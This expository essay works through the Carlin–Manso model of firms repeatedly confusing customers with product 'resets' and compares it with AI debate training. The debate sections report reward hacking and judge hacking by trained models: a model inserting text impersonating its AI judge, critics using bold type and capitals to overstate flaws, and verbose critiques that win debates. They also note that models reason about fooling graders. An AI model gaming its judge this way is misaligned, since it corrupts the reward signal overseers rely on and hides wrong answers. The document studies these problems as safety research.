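# Obfuscation and learning in repeated markets and in AI debate training

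## What obfuscation and learning mean in markets and in AI debate

Obfuscation means making an offer or an argument harder to evaluate to gain from the other side's confusion. Economists have studied it mostly in retail markets, where a firm can sell several versions of nearly the same thing at different prices. Suppose a company runs two money market funds that hold almost identical short-term, low-risk debt. One charges a yearly fee of 0.2 percent, the other 0.8 percent. Customers who understand the offer buy the cheap fund. The others cannot tell the two apart and pick at random, so about half of them pay four times the fee they need to. If 40 of every 100 customers understand the offer, about 30 buy the expensive fund, and that number falls to about 10 once 80 understand it.

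So the company loses income as its customers learn, but it can change the line-up. It launches a third fund with a low fee and slowly raises the fee on the old cheap one. Attentive customers notice and move. The rest stay in a fund that was the right choice last year but no longer is. The economists Carlin and Manso (2010), in *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication*, use a similar example to introduce a mathematical model of when a firm should confuse its customers again. They call changing the line-up "refreshing" the population. It is an example of a reset, which here means any change of product or tactic that makes what people have learned useless. In the model, experts understand every new offer at once, while non-experts must learn again after each reset. The sophisticated share is the fraction of customers who can pick the best offer at a given moment.

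A new product is not always a reset. Carlin and Manso count 8,029 American mutual funds in 2007, with 21,631 share classes, and grant that some of this variety may serve investors who had no suitable fund before. It can be hard for an outsider to tell a useful launch from a confusing one.

A dispute over savings accounts at the American bank Capital One illustrates the sums involved. According to AARP, an organization for older Americans, the bank created an account called 360 Performance Savings in 2019 and stopped opening new 360 Savings accounts, but kept the existing ones. Fortune (2025) reported that the federal consumer finance regulator alleged the old account paid 0.30 percent from December 2020 until at least August 2024. The new account's rate rose from 0.40 percent in April 2022 to 4.35 percent at the start of 2024. At the early 2024 rates, $10,000 earns $30 a year in the old account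 and $435 in the new one. Customers brought a class action alleging that the bank never told them about the better account. Capital One denied wrongdoing and agreed to a $425 million settlement. Quartz (2026) reported that, according to court documents, about 75 percent of the affected customers had remained on the lower rate. That fits slow learning, though some of them may have known about the new account and not bothered to move a small balance. The bank also changed its line-up only once, while the firm in the economic model does so repeatedly.

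### AI debate as a training method

AI debate raises a similar problem, with arguments in place of products. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers are too hard for people to check. Developers commonly train such systems by having people rate their answers, which fails when the rater cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. In a debate, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

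In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this single line of dispute to a point that the judge can assess, without having thought of passports or compared every destination in the world. Irving and colleagues compare this with watching two professionals play one game of Go, where an amateur can count the score but could not have found the moves.

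A judge weaker than the debaters might still be able to supervise them this way. That depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, an opponent can usually expose a lie, so honesty becomes the better way to win, and training debaters to win produces honest answers. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others. It could fail, for example, when a debater makes an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion that contains a flaw neither debater can locate.

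The purpose of all this is training. Once training is over, a user can ask a question and take the first answer without any debate. Many later experiments also drop the symmetry between the debaters: one AI, the proposer, offers an answer, and the other, the critic, argues against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used this form at Google DeepMind to train a model on mathematics problems. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

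Their judge was a smaller, less capable AI model than the one in training. Irving and colleagues had expected human time to be too expensive for every debate and had suggested training models to predict the human verdict. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which no person can assess quickly. They expect each generation of AI systems to judge the next, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

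### Reinforcement learning and judge hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In debate, the judge's verdict determines the reward. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge for eight separate votes on each exchange. If six favored the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The algorithm had no access to the correct answer, so if a false solution had won all eight votes, the proposer would have received the full reward and training would have made similar solutions more common.

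This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model scores highly by a route that its developers did not intend. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes a simulated boat that circled to collect bonus items instead of finishing the race, and a digital claw that hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer believed it had grasped it. Reward hacking does not require an intention to deceive. The claw's position happened to earn approval, and training reinforced it. More recent models do reason explicitly about how to fool a grader, and Rogero finds that researchers still have no remedy that holds up as capabilities grow.

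Judge hacking is the same thing when the score comes from a judge. A debater wins reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use the term for exploiting human weaknesses such as prior beliefs and intuitions. AI judges also have weaknesses. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on the judge's verdict with no opponent, the model began to insert remarks impersonating the judge into its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its share of correct answers fell.

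A critic is meant to prevent this by pointing out the trick, but the critic is rewarded by the same judge and can hack it too. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found critiques that used bold type and capital letters to present a solution's supposed flaw as catastrophic and irrefutable. Obfuscation is only one way to hack a judge. A clear argument may also win for the wrong reason, by appealing to what the judge already believes.

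### What it means for obfuscation to outpace learning

"Obfuscation outpaces learning" can mean three things: that new confusions arrive more often, that sellers or debaters fool people more on average, or that the wasted effort exceeds the benefit of learning. A hypothetical case shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose that a reset confuses every customer, and that the confused share then falls linearly to zero over the learning time. Someone publishes a buyer's guide that speeds up learning, and the firm reacts by changing its products more often.

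| Case | Time to learn | Time between resets | Resets per year | Average share confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 12 months | 12 months | 1 | 50% |
| Good guide, mild reaction | 3 months | 6 months | 2 | 25% |
| Weak guide, strong reaction | 8 months | 2 months | 6 | 87.5% |

Customers face new confusions more often with either guide. The weak guide leaves them more confused than before. The good guide halves the average share of confused customers, because customers are fully informed for the second half of each cycle. Counting only product launches would make even the good guide appear to have backfired.

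Waste is separate from what customers lose. In the basic version of their model, Carlin and Manso treat an excessive fee as a transfer from customer to firm, which leaves society as a whole no poorer. The waste is what the firm spends on resets. By that measure even the good guide does harm, since the firm now pays for two resets a year instead of one. A regulator concerned with customers' savings would rank the cases differently. Carlin and Manso also consider other losses, including the time people take to become experts and the money that confused people keep out of the market. Whether learning did more good than harm therefore depends on whose losses one counts.

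All three claims carry over to debate training, with some adjustment. A count of new persuasive tactics would correspond to the frequency of resets, but it would be a poor measure of how often those tactics succeed. Measuring that requires tracking the judge's error rate over the course of training. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports 196 written responses from debates in which one debater used an argument built on a cognitive bias. The judges sided with that debater in 121 of them. This is a worrying level of error, but it does not show whether the same judges would do better or worse after a hundred debates.

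A deceived judge and a wrong final answer are different failures. Brown-Cohen and Kenton use only the proposer's first answer in practice, and they accept that the critic may lie as long as that answer is right. An unfair critic could mislead the judge quite often and still push the proposer towards more careful solutions. In a market, the deception and the harm are not separate in this way, because the confused customer is also the one who pays.

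Kenton and colleagues report that debate takes more training steps than training without an opponent and is harder to run. Much of this extra effort is useful if the critic finds real mistakes, but some clearly goes to countering judge hacking. They had to limit the length of critiques because the critic otherwise won almost every debate by being wordy, and the limit also cuts short a critic with a subtle and correct objection.

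### Who can learn during debate training

In the two-fund market, the customers learn. The judge plays the customers' role in debate training, but whether the judge learns anything depends on how the developers set up the training.

Human judges may improve with practice. Irving and colleagues list practice and teaching among several possible remedies for belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. Testing whether practice helps would require people to judge many debates while the debaters' tactics change. Carro and colleagues had each human participant judge only one debate, so that no debate could influence the verdict on another. Accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. Participants learned something about the question they were judging, but the study didn't test whether people learn to see through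 debaters.

Developers can also retrain a judge model on the debaters' newer arguments, which resembles sending customers a new guide whenever a product changes. But someone has to supply correct verdicts on those arguments, and debate exists for questions on which correct verdicts are scarce. If humans supply the verdicts, the retrained judge may learn their blind spots. Kenton and colleagues mention updating the source of reward during training as an alternative to debate. They think debate is more likely to keep up with more capable models, because it uses the model's own growing ability to help the judge.

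The judge may instead stay fixed, as it did in the study by Kenton and colleagues. It was also fixed in the first small experiment by Irving and colleagues, where two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed and revealed the image to the judge one pixel at a time. The judge, a pretrained image classifier, identified 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels and 88.9 percent when the debaters chose the six. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed because training it alongside the debaters would have assumed knowledge of the right answers, and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge.

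If the judge is fixed, only the debaters can learn. The critic then acts like a rival firm that profits by telling customers about the other firm's trick. The two-fund example has no such rival. The reason for a reset also changes. The fund company pays to alter its line-up because its customers have caught on. A fixed judge never catches on, so a trick that works early in training keeps working until the opposing debater learns to expose it.

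## The Carlin–Manso model: when a firm confuses its customers again

A fund company that changed its line-up every month would probably spend more on new products than it gained from confused customers. If it waited ten years, most customers might find the cheap fund long before the next change. Carlin and Manso built their model, published in final form in 2011, to find the best interval between these extremes. That interval depends heavily on how fast customers learn. Faster learning can make the firm change its line-up more often, but if customers learn fast enough, the firm stops changing it.

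### Customers, learning and profit

In the model, a single firm sells a family of mutual funds. At any moment one fund is clearly better than the rest, for instance because it charges a lower fee. Every customer buys one fund, and in the basic version nobody leaves the market. A fraction x₀ of customers are experts, and the other 1 − x₀ are non-experts, who pick at random until they learn which fund is best. Uninformed customers infer nothing from a recent change in the line-up. The sophisticated share at time t, x(t), consists of the experts plus the non-experts who have learned since the firm last reset the line-up.

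Between resets this share only rises. Carlin and Manso first write the learning process in a general form, dx/dt = f(λ, x), where f is positive and increases with the learning speed λ. The simplest case is a market in which customers learn on their own, by reading newspapers or a fund's prospectus. Each uninformed customer then has the same chance of finding out in any short period, and the share follows

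dx/dt = λ(1 − x), which gives x(t) = 1 − (1 − x₀)e^(−λt).

A non-expert takes an average time of 1/λ to learn. The model has no fixed unit of time, but a year suits the 3 percent interest rate in Carlin and Manso's examples. If half the customers are experts and λ is 1, the sophisticated share is 50 percent just after a reset, 82 percent after one year and 93 percent after two.

The firm earns a per year from an informed customer and b from an uninformed one, with b greater than a. In the two-fund example with fees of 0.2 and 0.8 percent, a customer with $10,000 pays $20 a year in the cheap fund and $80 in the expensive one. An informed customer brings in $20, so a is 20. An uninformed customer picks either fund with equal chance and brings in $50 on average, so b is 50. The firm's total income at time t is

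π(t) = a·x(t) + b·(1 − x(t)),

which falls towards a as customers learn. The firm collects at least a from everyone whatever it does, so only the gap b − a affects the timing of resets.

At any moment the firm can pay a fixed cost c to return the share of sophisticated customers to x₀. It can do this, for example, by launching a fund, altering its fees or changing the quality of what it sells.

*Demand Curves and the Pricing of Money Management* (Christoffersen and Musto, 2002) describes the pricing behind the slowly rising fee in Carlin and Manso's example. Christoffersen and Musto wanted to explain why funds charge different prices. Investors who react to performance leave weak funds, so those who remain are less sensitive to performance. They found that past departures significantly affected the current prices of retail funds, but not those of institutional funds. When a retail fund gained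 shareholders through a merger, the estimated effect on its demand predicted its price change.

These findings support the half of the example in which a firm charges more to customers who stay. They are weaker evidence for a reset, because a firm can raise the price for these customers without launching anything to confuse them, and customers may stay for reasons other than confusion. The fee in the example also rises gradually, while a reset in the model happens instantly.

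### Why the best plan is a fixed interval

The firm can choose any dates for its resets, but Carlin and Manso prove in their Proposition 1 that it does best to space them equally. Each reset returns the sophisticated share to x₀ and leaves a, b, c and λ unchanged. The firm then faces the same problem it faced at the start, so the same interval is best again.

Suppose the firm resets every t years and discounts future money at the interest rate r. Let V be the present value of all its future profits, counted from just after a reset. V consists of the income from one cycle and, at the end of that cycle, another V less the cost of the reset:

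V = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−rs)π(s)ds + e^(−rt)(V − c).

Solving for V gives

V = [∫₀ᵗ e^(−rs)π(s)ds − e^(−rt)c] / (1 − e^(−rt)),

and the firm picks the t that makes V largest. An uneven schedule cannot beat this. Take V at its highest value, and consider a single cycle of any other length followed by a return to the best plan. That combination cannot be worth more than V, because otherwise the firm could repeat the odd cycle forever and beat the best fixed interval. The proof applies this inequality to every cycle of the uneven schedule, discounts each one to the present and adds them up. The V terms cancel one after another until only the first is left, and the sum shows that the whole uneven schedule is worth at most V.

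### The moment when a reset pays

Proposition 2 gives the condition for the best interval, which Carlin and Manso write as t*:

(1 − e^(−rt))π(t) − r∫₀ᵗ e^(−rs)π(s)ds + rc = 0.

Substituting V into the condition gives a form that is easier to interpret, π(t*) = r(V − c). If the firm resets now, it pays c and receives a freshly confused market worth V. By delaying, it gives up the interest on V − c each year. It therefore keeps the old line-up while its current income is above that amount, and resets when income falls to it.

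There is at most one such moment, because the left side of the original condition equals rc, which is positive, at t = 0 and falls continuously as more customers become informed. If c is at or above a limit that Carlin and Manso call c̄, the left side never reaches zero and the firm never resets. This limit is the present value of the extra income the firm would collect from temporary confusion if it never changed its products. For customers who learn on their own, c̄ is (b − a)(1 − x₀)/(r + λ). A firm gains little from confusion that soon disappears by itself, so even a modest cost deters the firm from resetting.

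The proposition also shows that the interval shortens as b rises, because each confused customer is worth more, and lengthens as a rises, because the firm then loses less when a customer learns. A higher c also lengthens it. Carlin and Manso predict from this that firms should change their products more often, and sell more near-duplicates, in types of fund where prices vary widely. To their knowledge, nobody had yet tested this prediction.

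### Why the interval is U-shaped in learning speed

The effect of λ is less obvious, because faster learning both raises and lowers the value of a reset. More customers have learned by any given date, so the firm has more learning to undo, but the new confusion also ends sooner.

When learning is very slow, few customers have caught on and a reset would change little, so the firm waits. As λ rises, the firm loses income sooner and resets earlier. When λ is very high, customers work out the new line-up almost as soon as it appears, and the firm cannot earn back the cost of a reset. Under Proposition 3, t* goes to infinity at both ends, provided that almost nobody learns within a given time when λ is close to zero and almost everybody does when λ is very large. In Carlin and Manso's examples, the interval is a U-shaped function of λ. They had already drawn the same curve in a 2009 draft, for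 a seller whose products could be credit cards as well as funds.

The published proof states that the firm stops resetting altogether once λ is small enough. This cannot be right for customers who learn on their own, because the limit c̄ grows as λ falls, as Carlin and Manso show in their Proposition 9. The firm never resets if λ is exactly zero, but for any positive λ it eventually resets if the cost is below c̄. The interval gets longer as λ approaches zero, so the U-shape still holds.

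### A worked example

Carlin and Manso plot their curves for a = 10, b = 15, c = 1 and x₀ = 0.5. The figures that follow are new calculations from their model with these values, for customers who learn on their own. They leave out discounting to simplify the arithmetic. The resulting intervals in the table differ by about 2 percent or less from those at a 3 percent interest rate.

Without discounting, the firm maximizes its average profit per year. Just after a reset half the customers are uninformed, and each brings in 5 more than an informed one, so the extra income is (b − a)(1 − x₀) = 2.5 a year. It then shrinks at the rate λ. If the firm resets every t years, its average profit is

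a + [2.5(1 − e^(−λt))/λ − c]/t.

With λ = 1, resetting every six months earns the firm 9.97 a year, slightly less than the 10 it would earn in the long run if it never reset. Resetting every one or two years earns 10.58, and every three years 10.46. Profit is highest, at 10.63 a year, when the firm resets every 1.38 years. By then, 87 percent of customers are informed and current income has fallen from 12.5 to 10.63, the same as average profit after reset costs. Resetting when the two are equal is the rule from Proposition 2 without the interest rate.

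Profit is nearly the same for any date between one and two years, so a firm could choose a date far from the best one and lose little. It would be hard to tell from a real company's launch dates alone whether it was following the model's rule.

To find the best interval for other learning speeds, let u = λt. This is the time between resets measured in average learning times, so u = 2 means that the firm waits twice as long as a non-expert needs to learn on average. Setting the derivative of average profit to zero gives

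1 − (1 + u)e^(−u) = λc/[(b − a)(1 − x₀)].

The left side rises from 0 to 1 as u goes from 0 to infinity. With these values the right side is λ/2.5, so the equation has a solution only when λ is below 2.5. The overpayment in the last column is how much more customers pay in total than they would if everyone were informed.

| Learning speed λ | Average time to learn (years) | Time between resets (years) | Average sophisticated share | Reset spending per year | Overpayment per year |
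|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.14 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 2.15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.38 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | never resets | tends to 1 | 0 | tends to 0 |

The interval between resets is shortest, at about 1.34 years, when λ is also about 1.34. Above that value, faster learning makes resets rarer. At λ = 2.5 the firm stops resetting, because even if it never reset again, a reset would earn only 2.5/2.5 = 1 in total, which is equal to its cost.

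On the slow-learning side of the U, the interval between resets lengthens gradually as λ falls, to about nine years at λ = 0.01. On the fast-learning side, it is still only about three years at λ = 2.49, just before resets end. A program that speeds up learning could therefore seem to have little effect on how often firms change their products until it is very close to stopping those changes.

The other quantities affect the interval as Proposition 2 states. With λ = 1, raising b from 15 to 20 doubles the gain from each confused customer and shortens the interval from 1.38 to 0.82 years. Raising the cost from 1 to 1.8 instead lengthens it from 1.38 to 2.54 years.

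### More resets, but fewer people fooled

When λ rises from 0.1 to 1, so that customers learn ten times faster, waste rises but confusion falls. The firm resets more than twice as often, and its reset spending rises from 0.32 to 0.73 a year. Carlin and Manso's basic measure counts only this spending as a loss to society, so by that measure faster learning does harm. But the average sophisticated share rises from 0.57 to 0.73, and customers overpay by 1.36 a year instead of 2.15. The firm spends more on resets and collects less from confused customers, so its profit falls by about 1.20 a year.

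Customers are better off despite the more frequent resets because the interval between resets shrinks by less than the time they need to learn. At λ = 0.1, the firm resets after 0.31 average learning times, when most non-experts have not yet learned. At λ = 1, it resets after 1.38 average learning times.

Without discounting, a higher λ can never raise the average share of confused customers in this version of the model, whatever the values of a, b, c and x₀. In the equation for u, the right side grows with λ and the left side grows with u, so a higher λ always means a larger u. The average sophisticated share depends only on u and x₀, and it rises with u. The same argument applies when customers learn from each other, since λ again only speeds up a learning curve of fixed shape.

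The result fits poorly with the paper's abstract, in which Carlin and Manso warn that educational initiatives may increase wasteful obfuscation, "further disorienting investors and decreasing overall welfare." In a footnote they add that more frequent resets cause non-experts to "fall further behind." Manso put the point more strongly in *When a little knowledge really is dangerous* (2010), an MIT news article: "Small increments of education can hurt everyone." According to the article, unsophisticated investors pay higher fees in some of the scenarios he and Carlin studied. The basic model supports the claim about waste when learning starts out slow, but it doesn't support the idea that faster learning leaves customers more confused on average or makes them pay more.

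"Disorienting" is a fairer description if it refers to how often people lose what they have learned. Averaged over the cycle, resets make about 4 percent of all customers uninformed again each year at λ = 0.1, 27 percent at λ = 1, and 32 percent at λ = 2. The figure is higher at λ = 2 than at λ = 1, even though resets are slightly less frequent, because more customers are informed when each reset happens. A customer who has to work out the best fund every sixteen months could reasonably feel more disoriented than one who never works it out, even while paying less.

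Whether this matters depends on the cost of relearning, which is zero in the basic model. Suppose instead that each customer who loses track has to spend time and effort worth k to catch up. Moving from λ = 0.1 to λ = 1 saves customers 0.79 a year in overpayments and adds about 0.23 relearning episodes per customer. Customers would be worse off only if k were above roughly 3.4, about two thirds of what an uninformed customer overpays in a year. That seems high for comparing the fees on two money market funds, but it could be realistic for a mortgage or a health insurance plan. Carlin and Manso's warning about harm to customers therefore depends on the further losses they consider outside the basic model.

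### What happens when resets become cheap

The average sophisticated share did not fall in any of these comparisons, but it does fall when resets cost the firm less. With λ still at 1, cutting the cost of a reset from 1 to 0.1 makes the firm reset every 0.31 years, or about every sixteen weeks, and lowers the average share from 0.73 to 0.57. That is the same share as in the market where customers learned ten times more slowly and a reset cost 1. The equation for u contains λ and c only as a product, so making resets ten times cheaper cancels the benefit of learning ten times faster.

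Waste again moves in the opposite direction. The firm makes more than four times as many resets, but each one costs so much less that its spending on them falls from 0.73 to 0.32 a year, while customers' overpayments rise from 1.36 to 2.15.

With c at 0.01, the firm resets about eleven times a year, and the average share is 0.52. As c approaches zero, the average share approaches x₀, which is 0.5 here. Non-experts still learn at the same speed, but the firm changes its products before more than a few of them can use what they know, so only the experts remain protected. This happens for any finite λ if resets are cheap enough.

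How hard it is to change tactics therefore matters as much as the speed of learning, and this may be very different in AI debate. Launching a fund takes staff, paperwork and marketing, while a trained debater can produce a new argument in seconds, though finding a new kind of argument that works may take many training steps. If a judge had to learn about each misleading tactic separately, and debaters could switch tactics with almost no effort, the judge would be in much the same position as the non-experts in this example.

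### The assumption that a reset erases everything

All of these results assume that a reset is complete, meaning that it returns the sophisticated share to exactly x₀ however many times the firm has done this before and however much non-experts had learned. A customer who has been through ten changes of line-up is then as easy to confuse as a newcomer. The assumption also makes every cycle identical and the fixed interval optimal.

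Real customers may keep some of their knowledge. A customer who has learned which fund is cheapest can lose that advantage when the firm launches another, but one who has learned to look up the fee in the prospectus can do the same for the new fund. In the model, only experts have this kind of general skill, and in the basic version their number never changes.

Suppose we change the example so that a reset confuses only half of the non-experts who had learned, chosen at random, while the firm still resets at a fixed interval. With λ = 1 and c = 1, the firm's best interval lengthens from 1.38 to about 2.17 years, and the average share of sophisticated customers rises from 0.73 to 0.89. The firm stops resetting once λ reaches 1.25 instead of 2.5. Partial memory protects customers because each reset fools fewer of them and the firm has less reason to reset.

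It would not protect customers against free resets. A firm that could change its products at no cost would confuse half of the informed non-experts, then half of those who were left, and continue until the sophisticated share was back near x₀. Customers would need knowledge that no reset can remove. If some non-experts became experts through experience, x₀ would rise over time, and so would the lowest level to which the firm could push the sophisticated share. At λ = 1 and c = 1, resets would no longer be profitable once experts made up 80 percent of customers. New, inexperienced customers could delay or prevent this if they entered the market as fast as existing ones became experts.

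## What education, expertise and competition do to obfuscation in theory

Experts are the only customers a reset cannot confuse, so training more of them may protect a market. In Carlin and Manso's model, whether this reduces resets depends on how the other customers learn. More experts always mean fewer resets when customers study alone, but can mean more resets when customers learn from each other, because experts can teach the others.

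### Studying alone and learning from other customers

In the calculations so far, customers study alone, with dx/dt = λ(1 − x), so an uninformed customer's chance of learning does not depend on how many experts there are.

In the other process, customers learn from friends, relatives, co-workers or advisers. Each customer meets randomly chosen others at an average rate of λ meetings a year. An uninformed customer who meets an informed one learns which fund is best, so the chance of learning depends on how many people already know:

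dx/dt = λx(1 − x), which gives x(t) = x₀e^(λt) / [(1 − x₀) + x₀e^(λt)].

When customers learn from each other, learning starts slowly, is fastest when half of them are informed, and slows again as uninformed customers become scarce. The difference from studying alone is large when experts are rare. If 1 percent of customers are experts and λ is 1, about 64 percent are informed after a year of studying alone, but fewer than 3 percent after a year of learning from each other.

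Proposition 4 describes how the number of experts affects when the firm resets. Ignoring discounting, the firm resets when its income since the last reset exceeds what it would have earned over the same period at today's lower rate by the cost c. The decision therefore depends on how much the sophisticated share has risen since the last reset. Experts don't add to that rise because they were informed all along. More experts make the firm wait longer if they slow the share's rise, a condition Carlin and Manso write as ∂²x/∂x₀∂t < 0.

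When customers study alone, this quantity is −λe^(−λt), which is always negative because an extra expert only leaves the firm one fewer person to confuse. When customers learn from each other, it is positive until half of them are informed, because the extra expert matters more as a teacher early in the cycle, and negative afterwards. (The formula in the 2010 draft has a sign error that would make the quantity positive throughout, though the text below it correctly states that it can take either sign.) The interval between resets is long when there are no experts, since nobody can learn and the firm has nothing to undo, and also when almost everyone is an expert, since the firm has almost nobody to confuse. It is shorter in between.

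The table shows new calculations for both processes, using the values from the earlier worked example (a = 10, b = 15, c = 1, λ = 1 and no discounting).

| Share of experts | Years between resets, studying alone | Average share informed, studying alone | Years between resets, learning from each other | Average share informed, learning from each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.83 | 33% | 2.62 | 5% |
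| 10% | 0.89 | 40% | 1.50 | 20% |
| 30% | 1.06 | 57% | 1.28 | 45% |
| 50% | 1.38 | 73% | 1.42 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.29 | 88% | 2.09 | 85% |
| 80% | never resets | tends to 100% | 3.98 | 95% |

Among customers who learn from each other, raising the share of experts from 1 to 30 percent halves the time between resets. It also raises the average share of informed customers from 5 to 45 percent.

### Small and large education programs

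Carlin and Manso distinguish policies that speed up learning, such as disclosure rules or subsidized information websites, from policies that create experts, such as personal finance lessons in secondary school. They judge both kinds of policy by how much the firm spends on resets.

By that measure, a small program can do harm, and a program may have to be large to do good. In the earlier example, a firm whose customers need two years to learn on their own resets every 1.65 years. A program that speeds up learning has to cut the learning time to about five and a half months before the firm resets less often than it did without the program. When customers learn from each other, a program that creates experts has to raise their share from 10 percent to about 55 percent before resets become rarer. If customers study alone, any increase in the number of experts helps.

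Carlin and Manso suggest that where learning is slow, a government might do better to make learning harder. That follows from their measure, but customers would pay more. Creating experts involves the same trade-off. In the table above, when customers learn from each other, increasing the share of experts from 10 to 30 percent raises reset spending from 0.67 to 0.78 a year but lowers customers' overpayments from 4.00 to 2.75.

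In *When a little knowledge really is dangerous*, Manso says that educating everyone would solve the problem but would be very expensive. One cheaper option is a default, such as a safe pension fund that employees get unless they choose another. Carlin and Manso did not model defaults but expect them to work by making people experts "by proxy." Manso also warns that people who accept a default stop doing research, so others can no longer learn from them. *The Consumer Protection Paradox*, a legal article presented on the blog of the advocacy group Public Citizen, extends this worry to consumer protection in general. People learn to choose better from some small losses, and rules that prevent those losses also prevent the learning. But people learn nothing from a loss when delay, opacity or deliberate noise hides its cause. A fee that rises slowly in a fund the customer chose years ago seems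 closer to this kind of loss.

### Who takes part and who becomes an expert

Education campaigns often encourage people to start investing, and wider participation leads to more frequent resets (Proposition 5). If only a fraction φ of the population buys from the firm, its income shrinks in proportion, but a reset costs as much as before. With half the customers experts and studying alone, the firm in the worked example resets every 1.38 years if everyone takes part and every 2.99 years if half do. Below 40 percent participation, it never resets. Carlin and Manso predict that the line-up of widely held S&P 500 index funds should change more often than that of specialized precious metals funds.

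People can also stay out of the market because they expect to be confused. In Proposition 6, each non-expert weighs the benefit of investing against how much they expect to overpay. More participants lead to more resets, which drive some participants out, so the market settles at a single level of participation. That level is lower when confused customers are more profitable or a reset costs less. The benefit that people give up by staying out goes to nobody, unlike an excessive fee, so it is a loss to society even by Carlin and Manso's narrow accounting.

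In Proposition 7, the number of experts can also change, because each customer can pay a one-time cost k at the start to become an expert. The cost varies between customers, and each pays it if the expected benefit B is at least k. The share of experts is therefore x₀ = G(B), the fraction of customers whose cost is at most B. Expertise is worth more when the firm resets often, so a higher b or a lower c produces more experts.

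When customers study alone, extra experts slow the resets and make expertise less valuable to the next person, so there is only one possible outcome. When customers learn from each other, extra experts may speed up the resets and make expertise more valuable, so the same market could settle with few experts or many. The proof considers only this effect through resets. It leaves out that more experts also make it easier for others to learn for free, which should discourage some people from paying for expertise.

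This limits the damage from very cheap resets, because x₀ rises in response and the firm can confuse fewer customers. But people spend time and money becoming experts, which is a further loss from obfuscation.

### Why more firms may mean fewer resets

Proposition 8 replaces the single seller with n identical firms. Informed customers can find the best fund in the market, so any firm that earns something from them loses them to a slightly better offer, and competition drives a to zero. Uninformed customers cannot compare funds, so they spread evenly over the firms and pay v, the most they are willing to pay. Each firm serves only 1/n of them but still bears the full cost of its own resets. Firms therefore wait longer to reset as n grows, and with enough firms resets stop.

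If v is 5 and the other values stay as in the worked example, a single firm resets every 1.38 years, two firms each reset every 2.99 years, and three never reset. Adding a second firm can still raise total spending, even though each firm resets less often. If customers need ten years on average to learn, a single firm resets every 3.14 years and spends 0.32 a year, while two firms each reset every 4.66 years and together spend 0.43. Carlin and Manso acknowledge that the effect of competition on total spending is ambiguous.

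The result requires some of the cost to be fixed, but Carlin and Manso show that the rest can grow with a firm's market share. They also warn that the result may not hold in every market. More firms could make comparison harder, which would lower λ or x₀ and might increase obfuscation.

Carlin's earlier model, *Strategic Price Complexity in Retail Financial Markets* (2009), reaches the opposite conclusion, that more firms lead to more obfuscation, as Gu and Wenzel (2014) note in *Strategic obfuscation and consumer protection policy*. Firms in that model choose a price and a level of complexity once, at the same time, and every firm's complexity reduces the number of customers who can compare offers. A likely reason for the result is that with many rivals, a firm has little chance of offering the lowest price and winning the informed customers, so it relies more on the confused ones. In Proposition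 8, by contrast, the informed customers bring in nothing however many firms there are, and extra firms only divide up the confused ones.

### Why rivals may not expose a trick

A competitor could also tell customers what the other firm is hiding, which neither of Carlin's models includes. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why this may not be a good way to win business.

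In their example, a hotel room costs the Hilton chain $100 to supply. A typical guest spends another $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which cost the hotel nothing. Guests do not think about these extras when they book. Competition pushes the room price down to $80, so the hotel just covers its costs. A rival called Transparent advertises Hilton's charges for extras and offers rooms for $100 with free extras. A guest who understands the advertisement can stay at the Hilton for $80, bring a mobile phone and take a taxi. If that inconvenience is worth $10, the stay costs $90 in all, still less than the $100 at Transparent. Transparent therefore gains no guests, although Hilton loses the income from extras.

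Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing": educating customers makes them less profitable to every firm. It occurs even if advertising is free and reaches everyone, but it assumes that firms use the income from extras to lower the main price and that informed customers can avoid the extras cheaply. In a fully competitive market, hidden prices can persist if the share of naive customers is greater than e/p̄, where e is the cost of avoiding the extras and p̄ is their highest possible price. For the hotel, this threshold is 10/20, or one half. With fewer naive guests, the extras bring in too little money to subsidize the room, and hotels do better by openly charging $10 for them.

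Gabaix and Laibson also let customers learn from experience. If each customer has four occasions to buy the extra and naive customers catch on after three, their proof guarantees that hidden prices can persist when more than two thirds of customers start out naive. If naive customers catch on after two, the proof no longer guarantees this for any share. Firms in this version choose their prices and what to hide only once, so they cannot respond to learning by changing either. Gabaix and Laibson do expect new kinds of hidden charges to keep appearing, and suggest that each starts out expensive and becomes cheaper as customers learn about it.

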